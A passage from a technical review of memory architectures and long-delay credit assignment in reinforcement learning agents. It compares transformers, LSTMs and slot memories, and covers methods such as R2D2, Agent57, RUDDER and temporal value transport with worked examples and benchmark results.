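| Memo | 3.24 MB | 29.6 | 10.6 | 0.5 | 93.9% |

At the length used in training, all four agents opened about the same number of doors. Over 4,000 steps, both agents with fixed-size memories opened more than those with growing memories. By then the growing memories were far longer than any in training, which probably explains part of the gap, so the result doesn't show that keeping everything is harmful in itself.

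A larger summary made little difference in the dark room, where the agent opened 45.3 doors in the last 500 steps with one vector and 45.9 with sixteen. How the agent updated the summary mattered more. When Wang, Xue and colleagues had it add each new summary to the old one instead of replacing it, the agent did as well as before in an unchanging room. But over repeated attempts at one maze, the number of goals it reached in the last 500 steps fell from 26.6 to 5.0, and the numbers in the summary grew to tens of times their normal size. The agent's storage is fixed only while it is acting, since training still replays whole tasks and needs more storage for longer ones. The agent also recovered in only about a third of the changed rooms.

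A fixed state keeps storage and computation from growing with the length of the task. The full-history transformer stores another 6 KB at each step, or about 5 GB after a day of ten decisions a second, and has more to search through at each decision. But a fixed state loses detail, which matters in CountRecall, where every card counts and keeping the full history gave the most accurate results. An agent with a fixed state has to drop details before it knows which of them a later decision will need. If it loses the position of a key, it can search the room again, but it can't recover a cue that appeared only once.

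## Giving an agent a store of past moments to search

An agent that keeps a separate record of each past step doesn't have to decide in advance which details matter, because it can search the records when it acts. Most such agents search with attention, the operation at the core of the transformer. They differ in how many records they keep, how they learn what each record should contain, and what they do when the store is full.

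### How attention retrieves a past step

For each stored step $i$, the network computes a key $k_i$, a vector that serves as a label for searching, and a value $v_i$, which holds the content to retrieve. (These keys have nothing to do with the ones that open doors.) From the current step it computes a query $q$, which describes what to look for. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) defines the result as a weighted sum of the values:

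$$\text{result} = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The dot product $q \cdot k_i$ is large when the query and key vectors point in the same direction. The exponentials turn these scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Suppose an agent at a junction has stored three steps. It saw a red light at step 1, an apple at step 2 and a blank sign at step 3. A red light has the value 1, a blue light −1, and anything else 0. The agent's query is $(4, 0)$.

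| Stored step | Key | $q \cdot k$ | Divided by $\sqrt2$ | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, red light | (1, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.9 | 0.768 | 1 |
| 2, apple | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 3, blank sign | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.1 | 0.187 | 0 |

The result is 0.768, which the policy can read as "red". If training doubles the query to $(8, 0)$, the match becomes sharper and the result rises to 0.94.

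The formula doesn't use a record's age, so a cue doesn't fade over time as it does in an LSTM with leaky gates. But every other record takes some of the weight. With 399 irrelevant steps in the store, each scoring 0, the red light's weight falls to 0.04 with the first query and 0.42 with the second. Attention also ignores the order of the steps, so transformers add information about each step's position or age.

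### What happens at the edge of the window

Suppose a transformer has a window of 100 steps and the agent picks up a coloured key at step 1. When the agent reaches the doors at step 401, it can search only steps 302 to 401, so it can't look back to the key. Cutting the episode into segments and processing each separately has the same effect. *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks* (2023) points out that no information then passes from one segment to the next, so the agent can't connect events further apart than one segment.

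*Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) connects the segments by saving each layer's outputs (its hidden states) from the previous segment. In the next segment, each layer computes its keys and values from both the saved states and the new steps, but its queries from the new steps only (*Efficient Transformers*, 2020).

Stacking layers extends the reach further. If two layers each have a window of four steps, including the current one, then at step 7 the second layer searches the first layer's outputs for steps 4 to 7. The output for step 4 draws on steps 1 to 4, so the total reach is seven steps. For two layers with a window of $n$, *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) gives the reach as $2n - 1$. However, information about step 1 is available to the second layer only if the first layer included it in its output for step 4. Outside the direct window, a transformer therefore has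 much the same problem as a recurrent network, because it must pass a cue on before it is clear whether the cue will be needed.

Training doesn't directly teach the network what to save, because Transformer-XL treats the saved states as constants. When the agent makes a wrong choice at the doors, no gradient reaches back to how the network encoded the pickup in an earlier segment. The network can still learn to search the states it has saved.

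### The Gated Transformer-XL

By 2019 transformers had overtaken LSTMs in language processing, but most reinforcement learning agents with a memory still used LSTMs. Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019) showed why in *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*. They tested agents on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in 3D worlds, with scores scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human gets 100. After 10 billion steps, an LSTM agent scored 99.3 and an agent with a standard Transformer-XL scored 5.0. Transformers are delicate to train even on language, where researchers raise the learning rate gradually or choose the starting weights with care, but these precautions seem insufficient when agents learn only from reward.

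In the standard design, each layer has two parts, an attention step and a small network. Each part adds its result to its input and then normalises the sum, which means rescaling it to a standard average and spread. In a 12-layer network, the current observation is rescaled 24 times before it reaches the policy. Parisotto and colleagues normalised only what goes into each part, which leaves a path for the observation to reach the policy without rescaling. If the untrained parts output values near zero, the agent starts out acting almost entirely on the current observation. They suggest that this helps because agents have to learn reactive behaviour, such as walking, before it is useful to remember where they have walked. Moving the normalisation alone raised the score to 107.0.

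The second change replaced the plain addition with a gate like the GRU's, but one that works between layers instead of between time steps. The gate blends the input to the attention or the small network with new content computed from that input and the output. A bias of 2 starts the gate at about 0.12, so at first 88% of the input passes through unchanged. The complete design, the Gated Transformer-XL, scored 117.6. It was also more stable. In a maze task with 25 training settings, training diverged in 16% of the runs with reordering alone and in none of the gated runs.

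The Gated Transformer-XL's lead over the LSTM narrowed when Parisotto and colleagues capped each task's score at 100, so that very high scores on some tasks couldn't make up for low ones on others. With the cap, the Gated Transformer-XL averaged 89.1 and the LSTM 84.0. The Gated Transformer-XL was also much larger, with 66.4 million weights to the LSTM's 9.25 million. A version with 22.4 million weights still averaged 111.5 without the cap, but the comparison includes no LSTM of that size.

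A robot task called Numpad gives clearer evidence about memory. The robot must learn by trial and error the order in which to press a set of floor pads, and any mistake clears its progress. After completing the sequence, it can get more reward by repeating it. The LSTM did badly with every number of pads, and didn't match the Gated Transformer-XL even when trained for twice as long. The Gated Transformer-XL did much better, though its score also dropped on the largest grid, 4 by 4.

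### MERLIN

A store is useful only if its records contain the details the agent will need later. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues, 2018) includes a comparison agent that writes a vector into an empty row of a table at every step and retrieves rows by similarity. Reward alone trains what this agent writes, so it learns to record a detail only when a later choice that depended on the detail happens to earn reward, and only if training traces that effect back to the step when the detail was written.

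Wayne and colleagues' agent, MERLIN, learns what to store by making predictions. One part compresses each observation from about 10,000 numbers to a few hundred or fewer and stores the result as a new row. This part is trained so that the compressed version can be used to reconstruct the observation and predict the return, and so that it matches what the agent predicted from its earlier records. The policy, the only part that learns by the usual trial and error, can read the store but not write to it. Each row also gains a weighted sum of the compressed observations that came after it, with later ones counting less, so a record of a landmark can include the goal that the agent found shortly afterwards.

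Too little weight on predicting the return made the records insensitive to reward, and too much made them lose other sensory details. Performance was good over a wide range in between.

The simplest test was the children's game in which players turn over cards two at a time to find pairs. MERLIN learned an optimal strategy, but an LSTM agent and the agent with a reward-trained store both failed. Their training covered the whole game at once, so the length of the delay can't have been the only obstacle. In one recorded game, MERLIN retrieved its record of the matching card one step before turning that card over.

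Another test resembles experiments on latent learning, in which animals learn facts before they have a use for them. The agent first collects apples in a T-shaped maze with a different object in each arm. It then collects more apples in a long corridor before returning to the maze, where the doors to both arms are now closed and a glass box shows one of the two objects. The agent has one chance to open the door to the matching object. MERLIN learned to do this, while the agents trained by reward alone chose at random.

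MERLIN's training traced effects back over only 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds of play, although the longest tasks lasted six minutes. It could learn what to record from the current observation, without waiting for a reward. Giving the reward-trained store ten times that training window helped on a few tasks, but it never matched MERLIN's performance. However, MERLIN's compression may lose a detail that contributes little to the image or to the expected return, even if a later decision depends on it.

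### Searching segments first

A flat list of records suits an agent that needs to recall one moment, but some events take many steps. In the Ballet task, no single step identifies a dance. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards mental time travel*, designed a memory for such cases called hierarchical chunk attention. It divides the past into chunks of fixed length, 32 steps in Ballet, and averages each chunk into a summary. To recall something, the network compares its query with all the summaries and picks the $k$ most relevant chunks. It then applies ordinary attention to the steps in each chosen chunk and adds up the results, weighted by each chunk's relevance.

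Searching $N$ chunks of $C$ steps this way takes about $N + kC$ comparisons instead of $NC$. A ballet of eight dances with long pauses lasts 464 steps, or 15 chunks. With $k = 1$, the network makes 15 comparisons to choose a chunk and 32 inside it, a tenth of what a full search requires.

| Percentage of correct choices | Hierarchical chunk attention | Gated Transformer-XL | LSTM | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
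| 2 dances, 16 steps apart | 99.8 | 96.9 | 97.4 | 50 |
| 8 dances, 16 steps apart | 98.1 | 65.7 | 25.2 | 12.5 |
| 8 dances, 48 steps apart | 97.2 | 49.2 | 29.7 | 12.5 |

The eight dances with short pauses fit within the Gated Transformer-XL's window, so its agent had the relevant steps in its store, but it often failed to use them. Lampinen and colleagues also tried a Transformer-XL that could attend only to its 16 best-matching steps, and it did no better, so spreading attention over too many steps doesn't explain the failures by itself. Retrieving neighbouring steps together seems to be what helped. The chunks didn't have to line up with the dances, and other chunk lengths worked about as well. Each result comes from three runs, and the Transformer-XL's results varied widely between runs.

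The agent also had to recall which of three boxes hid an object. With 30-second delays after each object appeared, it was right 91.7% of the time, compared with 46.1% for the Gated Transformer-XL and 34.8% for the LSTM, which is close to chance.

As in Transformer-XL, no gradient reaches the stored steps. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained all their agents to reconstruct the current image and any text as well as to earn reward. Without this extra training, the chunk memory did little or no better than chance in Ballet. This supports Wayne and colleagues' view that reward is a poor guide to what an agent should record. Lampinen and colleagues suggest adding temporal value transport, a method of passing credit back to recalled moments, for tasks in which the agent must first find the cue.

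### Stores that overwrite their records

Work from 2025 and 2026 has tried to keep separate records without letting the store grow. *ELMUR* gives each layer of a transformer a fixed number of slots, $M$. The network processes the episode in segments of $L$ steps and updates one slot per layer after each. It fills empty slots first. Once they are full, it picks the slot that has gone longest without an update and blends in the new content:

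$$m_{\text{slot}} \leftarrow \lambda\, m_{\text{new}} + (1 - \lambda)\, m_{\text{slot}}$$

All the other slots stay exactly as they were. Each slot's turn comes every $M \cdot L$ steps, so the old content loses half its weight after

$$H_{0.5} = M L\, \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-\lambda)}$$

steps. With ten slots, ten-step segments and $\lambda = 0.1$, that is about 660 steps.

An agent trained on three ten-step segments at a time made the correct turn every time in T-Maze corridors of up to a million steps. The half-life formula can't account for this unless $\lambda$ is tiny, because each slot in the example above would get 10,000 updates over a million steps. The network probably succeeds because it computes a slot's new content partly from its old content, so it can copy the cue forward at each update. The agent also learned by imitating correct demonstrations, so it never had to discover that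 the cue mattered. This makes the result hard to compare with those of agents that learn from reward.

The million-step corridor requires the agent to remember only one bit. The same design had the best success rate on 21 of 23 simulated robot tasks, but its results varied greatly by task. When the robot had to recall one of three colours, it succeeded 89% of the time. With five colours it succeeded 19% of the time, about the same as guessing. On the 48 POPGym tasks, its total score was 10.4, compared with 9.0 for an LSTM that also learned by imitation.

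Tests on the three-colour task suggest that ELMUR works best when it has little to overwrite. Its success rate was nearly perfect with at least as many slots as segments to remember, and dropped sharply with fewer. Several of these tests set $\lambda$ to 0, which stops the store from changing once it is full. Sharing one set of slots among all layers cut the score from 1.00 to 0.45.

Adaptive Learnable Experience Rewriting, or ALER, is aimed at tasks where old information becomes wrong. Shchendrigin and colleagues combined an LSTM with ten slots, and trained both from reward. At each step, the LSTM's state $h$ serves to search the slots and retrieve a vector $r$. A learned gate $g$ then mixes the two for the policy, $g \odot r + (1-g) \odot h$. A separate search chooses where to write:

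$$m_i \leftarrow (1 - w_i)\, m_i + w_i\, x, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The new content $x$ also comes from the LSTM's state. The weights $w_i$ tend to concentrate on one slot, so a single write can replace an outdated record and leave the others almost unchanged. The searches for reading and writing are separate, so the agent can read one slot and overwrite another in the same step.

The Endless T-Maze is one of four tasks that Shchendrigin and colleagues had built earlier to isolate this kind of overwriting. ALER succeeded every time in 15 of the maze's 16 versions and 82% of the time in the other. After training on ten corridors of ten steps each, it made no errors when the corridors were 30 steps long, whereas a plain LSTM agent never succeeded at that length. The Gated Transformer-XL succeeded in only 2% of episodes with ten ten-step corridors. But it also averaged only 50% in a single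 five-step corridor, where there is nothing to overwrite, so at least some of its failures had another cause.

These results don't show that overwriting requires separate slots. S5, a state-space layer with no slots, scored at least 80% in every version of the Endless T-Maze. Like ALER, it also scored at least 99% with every combination of meaning-changing markers in a corridor with two branches. With four branches and a marker that could reverse the cue, ALER scored highest at 83%, but a plain LSTM reached 77%, and S5 scored 55%. Much of ALER's success also comes from its own LSTM. When Shchendrigin and colleagues cut off the policy's access to the slots, success fell by 17 to 28 percentage points on the three tasks they tested. When the corridor ended in eight or sixteen branches instead of two, no agent succeeded more than 35% of the time. The rewards probably explain this better than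 a lack of memory does. An agent loses 1 point for a wrong turn and only 0.2 for running out of time, so one that hasn't yet learned to use the cue scores better by never choosing.

### What a searchable store costs

| Memory | What it keeps | What happens to an old record | Storage during an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | One state | Can change at every step | Fixed |
| Gated Transformer-XL | Recent steps, in every layer | Drops out of the window | Grows until the window is full |
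| MERLIN | One compressed row per step | Stays, with later events added | Grows |
| Hierarchical chunk attention | Every step, plus chunk summaries | Stays | Grows |
| ELMUR | A set of slots in every layer | Blends with new content | Fixed |
| ALER | Ten slots and an LSTM state | Stays until a write replaces it | Fixed |

In Parisotto and colleagues' experiments, the Gated Transformer-XL saved 512 steps in each of 12 layers, with 256 numbers per step, or about 1.6 million numbers in total. An LSTM carries hundreds or a few thousand, and ALER's ten slots hold 2,560. During training, a transformer compares every step in a sequence with every earlier one, so doubling the window roughly quadruples the comparisons. Hierarchical chunk attention reduces the searching but not the storage, and Lampinen and colleagues put its practical limit at tens of thousands of steps on 2021 hardware.

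The evidence is mixed on whether transformers need more training data than LSTMs. Ni and colleagues found that they did on tasks that require only a few recent steps. Parisotto and colleagues saw no such disadvantage on DMLab-30's more reactive tasks, where the Gated Transformer-XL slightly outscored the LSTM. But their agents trained thousands of times longer than Ni and colleagues' did on those short tasks, so slower early learning would have mattered much less. LSTMs can need more training when there is more to recall. In Ballet, for example, the LSTM needed far more than the transformer even with two dances.

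A store of past moments gives the agent a record that later steps don't change. This is most useful when one past event decides the outcome, as in the ordinary T-Maze, where transformers learned to solve corridors several times longer than LSTMs could. In the Endless T-Maze, only the latest cue matters, and the plain LSTM, with its much smaller memory, did far better than the Gated Transformer-XL.

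## Training memory when the reward comes late

A memory is useful only if the agent stores the cue when it appears and acts on it later. An agent can't easily learn either skill from reward without the other. On the conveyor belt from the first section, the agent sees a red or blue key and has to choose the matching door 400 steps later. A network that stores the colour but ignores it at the doors chooses correctly half the time, and so does one that would act on a stored colour but hasn't stored it.

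A small invented model makes the difficulty clearer. Let $s$ measure how strongly the memory at the doors reflects the key's colour, and let $u$ measure how strongly the choice of door depends on that part of the memory. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the agent is right with probability

$$p = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\, s\,u$$

A small increase in $s$ raises $p$ by $u/2$ times that increase, and a small increase in $u$ raises it by $s/2$ times. If both are 0, changing only one has no effect on $p$, so training has no gradient to follow. A new network's random weights usually put both slightly above 0. With both at 0.05, the agent is right 50.125% of the time, so learning starts very slowly, then speeds up because improving either skill increases the gain from improving the other. In the active T-Maze, which neither transformers nor LSTMs solved at 250 steps, the agent must also walk to the cue,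 which adds a third factor to the product.

One approach is to train the agent to store information without relying on reward. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, used a simplified form of MERLIN, whose memory learns by reconstructing observations and predicting the return. In their 3D version of Passive Visual Match, the agent faces a coloured square for five seconds, collects apples for 30 seconds, and then has to pick the same colour from four squares. The agent learned the task in about the same number of episodes whether the apple phase lasted 0 or 60 seconds. An LSTM agent did only slightly better than chance, and removing the reconstruction training also made the results worse. Because the reward comes soon after the choice of square, a discount factor of 0.96 was enough, even though it gives almost no weight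 to anything more than a few seconds ahead.

This doesn't help an agent that has to find the square first. That agent needs to learn that looking for the square leads to a reward, which comes only after the apples.

### What a delay costs

The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much a late reward can influence an early action. A reward $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps away keeps about 37% of its value, so that distance is a convenient measure of how far ahead an agent plans.

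| Discount factor | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | 500 steps away | 2,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 25 steps | 1.7% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 37% | 0.7% | almost 0 |
| 0.997 | 333 steps | 74% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Even with a higher discount factor, one-step updates pass information about a late reward back only one step at a time. Suppose all value estimates start at zero, and the agent updates each step's estimate once per episode, in the order it visits the steps, moving the estimate a tenth of the way to its target. In a 500-step corridor with a reward at the end, the estimate for the first step stays at zero until the 500th episode. It takes about 5,000 episodes to get halfway to the right value, even without discounting.

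An agent can instead learn from the total reward it received by the end of the episode. One success then reinforces every earlier step at once, but the total also includes every unrelated reward along the way. In the main version of Hung and colleagues' search task, Active Visual Match, the unrelated rewards are apples worth five points each, and their total has a variance of 630, or a standard deviation of about 25 points. Suppose the right square earns 10 points and a wrong one earns nothing. For an agent that already uses the cue perfectly, seeing it raises the average final reward from 2.5 to 10. About 90 episodes with the cue and 90 without are enough for that difference to reach twice its standard error. If the agent uses the cue so badly that seeing it raises the average by only one point, it needs about 5,000 of each. Unrelated rewards therefore slow learning most at the start, when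 the agent is still poor at using its memory.

Hung and colleagues tested this by changing the apple rewards. When apples were worth nothing, agents with discount factors close to 1 learned to look for the square. When each apple was worth one point, an agent with a discount factor of 0.998 learned slowly, and at five points none of the ordinary agents learned. In Key-to-Door, even an LSTM agent without discounting learned to take the key when the apple rewards varied little, but it did worse as they varied more. The delay stayed the same throughout, so noise from the apple rewards must explain much of the failure.

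### Backpropagation through time

The return tells an agent which actions worked well. To learn what to store, a recurrent network also has to work out how an earlier update of its state affected a later decision. The standard method, backpropagation through time, treats the network's steps as layers of one very deep network and works backwards through them. If $L_t$ is the error at step $t$, $h_k$ the state after step $k$ and $W$ the recurrent weights, the gradient is

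$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial W} = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial h_t}\, \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k}\, \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial W}$$

where the last factor counts only the direct effect of the weights at step $k$. If the agent picks a door at step 401, the term for $k = 1$ measures how the network's treatment of the key at step 1 affected that choice.

The computer has to store the intermediate results of every step until the backward pass is over. To limit this storage, most agents are trained on windows of the episode. Training treats the state entering each window as a constant and drops all terms from before it. With a window of 80 steps ending at the doors, the sum starts at step 322. If the state entering the window still contains the key's colour, the network can learn to read it there, but no term trains the network to store the colour at step 1.

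Predicting the return can sometimes train memory even when the reward comes late. In Key-to-Door, an agent with the key can expect more reward than one without it. Once the network's estimates reflect this, remembering the pickup improves its predictions within every window on the way to the door. Remembering the key's colour does not improve them if the agent does equally well with red and blue keys, because the expected return is then the same for both.

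An agent trained with a short window can still recall cues from further back. Gates that learn to hold a cue for 50 steps may also hold it for 500, and MERLIN, which learned what to store through prediction, trained with a window of only 20 steps. But if every cue in a task lies further back than the window, recall depends on such side effects of training.

### Replaying sequences with R2D2

Replay buffers create another difficulty for recurrent networks. DQN can train on a stored stack of frames alone, but an LSTM's action at step 330 also depends on its state after step 329. Training on a stored sequence of steps 330 to 409 therefore requires a starting state. A zero state is the simplest option, but it is wrong in the middle of an episode. Computing the right state means running the current network over the episode from the beginning, which *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve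 Hard Exploration Problems* avoids because it would make the software much more complex.

Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* and built an agent called R2D2. Many copies of the agent play at once, and a central process learns from the sequences they store. R2D2 saves the LSTM's state along with each sequence, so training can start from the saved state. But by then the network's weights have changed, and numbers that represented "red" in the old network may represent something else in the new one. R2D2 therefore also has a burn-in phase, in which the current network processes the first part of the sequence only to refresh its state, and the error is computed from the remaining steps.

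Suppose the burn-in covers steps 330 to 369 and the agent saw the key at step 1. A burn-in that starts from a zero state can't recover the key's colour, because the colour doesn't appear in those steps. A saved state can contain the colour, but possibly in an outdated form. Neither method extends the gradient back to step 1.

R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on the 57 Atari games and matched the best on DMLab-30. It was the first agent to exceed human-level performance on 52 of the Atari games.

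### Agent57 on Skiing and Solaris

Skiing and Solaris were among the five games where R2D2 still fell short. In Skiing, the player steers downhill through gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the time. The only reward comes at the end and depends on the total time, so the penalty for missing an early gate arrives much later. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) tried two fairly simple changes for such games. They doubled the training window from 80 to 160 steps (from about five to eleven seconds of play) and let the agent choose its discount factor during training.

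The tests include a variant of R2D2 that computes its training targets the same way as Agent57. Skiing scores are negative, and the best possible score is −3,272.

| Agent | Skiing | Solaris |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | −17,098 | 1,236 |
| Average human | −4,337 | 12,327 |
| R2D2 variant, 80-step window | −14,576 | 6,566 |
| R2D2 variant, 160-step window | −10,784 | 52,501 |
| R2D2 variant, discount factor fixed at 0.9999 | −4,596 | 14,815 |
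| Agent57, 80-step window | −4,279 | 17,254 |
| Agent57, 160-step window | −4,203 | 44,200 |

The longer window made a large difference in Solaris, as did the higher discount factor in Skiing. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues write that a fixed factor of 0.9999 beats the human score in Skiing, but the average they list is slightly below that score. Using 0.9999 on every game made the agent very unstable and lowered its overall results.

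The reason the longer window helped is less clear. It lets the gradient reach twice as far back and lets each update use rewards from twice as many steps. The second effect is probably small, because each later step gets at most 0.95 times the weight of the one before, which leaves less than 2% after 80 steps. That suggests the longer window helped by training the recurrent state better, but the experiment didn't test whether the agent remembered more. The agents' scores are also averages of only three runs, or six for the complete Agent57, taken at the point in training where each average was highest.

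Agent57 chooses one of 32 settings at the start of each episode. Each setting combines a weight for the novelty bonus with a discount factor between 0.99 and 0.9999. The agent tracks recent game scores under each setting and favours those with a high average, adding a bonus for settings it has rarely tried. It compares undiscounted scores, so a setting with a low discount factor isn't favoured just because it does well on discounted reward. In Skiing, the agent settled on a high discount factor soon after it began to learn. In Gravitar and several other games, it started with lower factors and more exploration, then moved to higher factors.

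Adding this mechanism to the R2D2 variant raised the number of games it played above human level from 52 to 54. In James Bond, the variant without the mechanism completed the game with about 30,000 points. With it, the agent learned to delay the end of the game and scored around 140,000.

The high discount factor made the returns noisier, so learning took longer. Agent57 passed the human score on Skiing only after 78 billion frames, about 41 years of play at the console's normal speed.

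### Mixing discount factors

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example in which an agent's preferred action changes twice as the discount factor rises. The agent can turn left for an immediate 10 points, or turn right for 0, then 50, then −50. Turning right is worth $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$, which is more than 10 only if $\gamma$ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the agent discounts the 50 too heavily to turn right, and above it, the agent gives the later loss enough weight to turn left.

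Their method learns ten sets of action values in parallel, each with its own discount factor between 0.5 and 1. A small network assigns weights $w_i(s)$ to them in each state $s$, and the agent acts on the mixture

$$Q_{\text{mix}}(s,a) = \sum_i w_i(s)\, Q_i(s,a)$$

Training adjusts the weights so that the mixture is consistent with undiscounted rewards. This lets the agent plan further ahead in some states than in others, whereas Agent57 uses one setting for a whole episode.

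Samiei and colleagues tested the method on three consecutive grid tasks, each lasting 4,000 episodes. The agent first had to collect 40 scattered rewards, then reach a goal while avoiding lava, and finally reach a jackpot of 36 points before it disappeared and collect eight small rewards worth 4 points in total. Over ten runs, it earned between 36 and 40 points per episode, close to the scores with the best single discount factors. The agent learned to reach the jackpot in every run but collected the small rewards less reliably. In five runs of the last task, it gave more weight to discount factors that work less well on their own.

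The tasks were small enough to store a value for every state and action in a table, and the agent saw the whole grid, so it needed no memory. Samiei and colleagues also set the learning rate by hand for each task and restarted exploration at every switch. They haven't yet compared the method with other ways of adapting the discount factor. The experiment supports choosing the horizon to fit the task, but it doesn't show that this helps an agent learn what to remember.

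### RUDDER

A different approach is to move the reward closer to the action that earned it. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a separate LSTM to predict, at every step, the total reward of the whole episode. If the prediction after step $t$ is $\hat g_t$, the agent's new reward is the change in the prediction:

$$r'_t = \hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1}$$

Suppose an agent in Key-to-Door, without the apples, takes the key in half of its episodes. The door is worth 5, so the predicted total reward starts at 2.5. Taking the key raises the prediction to 5 and gives the agent an immediate reward of 2.5, while leaving without it lowers the prediction to 0 and gives −2.5. The door itself no longer brings any reward. With the initial 2.5 included, the totals are still 5 and 0. A correction at the end for prediction errors ensures that the totals always match, so the best policy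 stays the same. With perfect predictions, the expected sum of all later rewards is zero at every step, so the agent can judge an action by its immediate reward.

The LSTM learns from finished episodes, whose total rewards are known, so this part is ordinary supervised learning. But if the screen shows the key in the agent's bag, the LSTM can predict the total reward from any later frame and miss the pickup. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore give it the differences between successive frames, which highlight the moment something changes. They also store a small collection of episodes with surprising rewards and train on them repeatedly, so the LSTM keeps learning from rare successes.

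In one test, Trace-Back, the agent makes 20 moves on a grid. Going up and then right loses 50 points immediately but earns 150 at the end, while any other start earns only an immediate 50. Later moves are random and don't affect the reward. RUDDER took an average of 1,049 episodes to learn the task. Q(λ), a standard method that also passes part of each update directly to earlier steps, took 186,874. When the delay grew from 20 to 25 steps, RUDDER's average rose to 1,237, while the average for SARSA(λ), a similar standard method, rose from 273,061 to 454,031.

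The results on Atari games were more mixed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to a PPO agent and trained it on 52 games for 200 million frames, with three runs per game. The agent's final score was higher with RUDDER than without it on 29 games and lower on 23, which is close to what chance would produce. RUDDER did better on four games the researchers selected because the rewards come late, including Bowling, where it raised the score from 56 to 192.

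They trace most failures to the LSTM. It learned slowly in Breakout, assigned misleading rewards in Hero and overfit the early levels of Q*bert. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent found too few rewards to redistribute. The LSTM also has trouble with very long sequences. On Atari it processed chunks of 512 steps and cut the gradient every 128, so its training window was limited even though the method was designed for long delays.

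RUDDER assumes the agent can see the full state. It would reward an agent for picking up a coloured key, but it wouldn't give the agent a memory of the colour or train the policy to store one.

Later methods replace the LSTM with simpler ways to divide the total reward among steps. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several. One spreads the total evenly over all steps. Another learns a reward for each step so that their sum matches the total, and a version that needs less computation estimates the sum from a random selection of steps.

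### Temporal value transport

Hung and colleagues' method, temporal value transport, uses the agent's own memory to decide where credit should go. Their agent stores a record of every step and searches the records by similarity. If it retrieves an old record while making a later decision or prediction, the old moment probably has something to do with the current one. The method therefore sends some of the value the agent now expects back to that moment. When a search at step $t'$ is strong enough to pass a threshold, the reward at each earlier step $t$ changes to

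$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\, w_{t'}[t]\, \hat V_{t'+1}$$

Here $w_{t'}[t]$ is the weight the search gave to the record of step $t$, $\hat V_{t'+1}$ is the predicted return at the next step, and $\alpha$ is a constant, 0.9 in one of the experiments. Suppose the agent reaches the final room at step 500, predicts a return of 8 at the next step, and gives a weight of 0.6 to its record of step 10. Step 10 then receives an extra reward of $0.9 \times 0.6 \times 8 = 4.32$. The steps in between receive no extra reward unless the search also retrieved them. The most recent $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps get no extra reward, because ordinary discounting already covers them.

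In Active Visual Match, with apples worth five points each, only the agent with value transport learned to search for the coloured square. It learned faster than the ordinary agents did when apples were worth nothing. With a discount factor of 0.96, the same agent without transport scored about 4.5 in the final phase, slightly above chance, because it sometimes came across the square by accident. The agent with transport also learned the task when the apple phase lasted 60 seconds.

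In the Key-to-Door task, an agent must pick up a key in the first phase to open a door for a reward in the last. The agent trained with Temporal Value Transport (TVT) was the only one that reliably took the key. It took the key by accident in a few early episodes, then learned to check its memory for the key when it reached the door, because this improved its prediction of the return. Each time it did so, TVT credited the earlier pickup with the value predicted at the door. The returns the agent learned from in the first phase varied almost a hundred times less than the undiscounted returns.

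A harder task had five phases. The agent had to take a key, collect apples, use the key to reveal a coloured square, collect more apples and choose the matching square. Value transport can work in stages, from the final choice to the square and from the square to the key. The agent that used it solved this task too, while all the other agents performed at chance in the final phase.

The method treats attention as a sign of what caused a reward, and this sign can be wrong. If the agent retrieves an irrelevant record when it expects a high return, the method rewards the irrelevant event. It also credits a retrieved event with the whole expected return, even though the event may have contributed only a small part. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that this may change which policy is best, a problem that RUDDER's redistribution avoids. On a set of tasks without long delays, Hung and colleagues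 found that transport mostly made no difference and slightly lowered performance on one. They describe the method as a heuristic and say that it learns slowly. The agent must also first find the key or the square by accident.

### Synthetic returns

*Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) doesn't depend on what the agent retrieves. It trains a model to explain each reward as the sum of a part that the current state predicts and contributions from earlier states:

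$$r_t \approx b(s_t) + g(s_t) \sum_{k<t} c(s_k)$$

The baseline $b$ depends only on the current state. The contribution $c(s_k)$ is the synthetic return of an earlier state, and the gate $g$, between 0 and 1, determines how much earlier states count toward the current reward. In Key-to-Door, the same door sometimes gives a reward of 5 and sometimes nothing, and the baseline can't predict which. The model can reduce its error by giving a high $c$ to the state in which the agent takes the key. The agent then receives $c(s_t)$ as an extra reward as soon as it reaches state $s_t$, however late the real reward comes.

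In the main result, an agent with synthetic returns solved Skiing 25 times faster than the best published agent at the time. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames, so a 25-fold speedup over it would mean about 3 billion, which is still a lot of play for one game.

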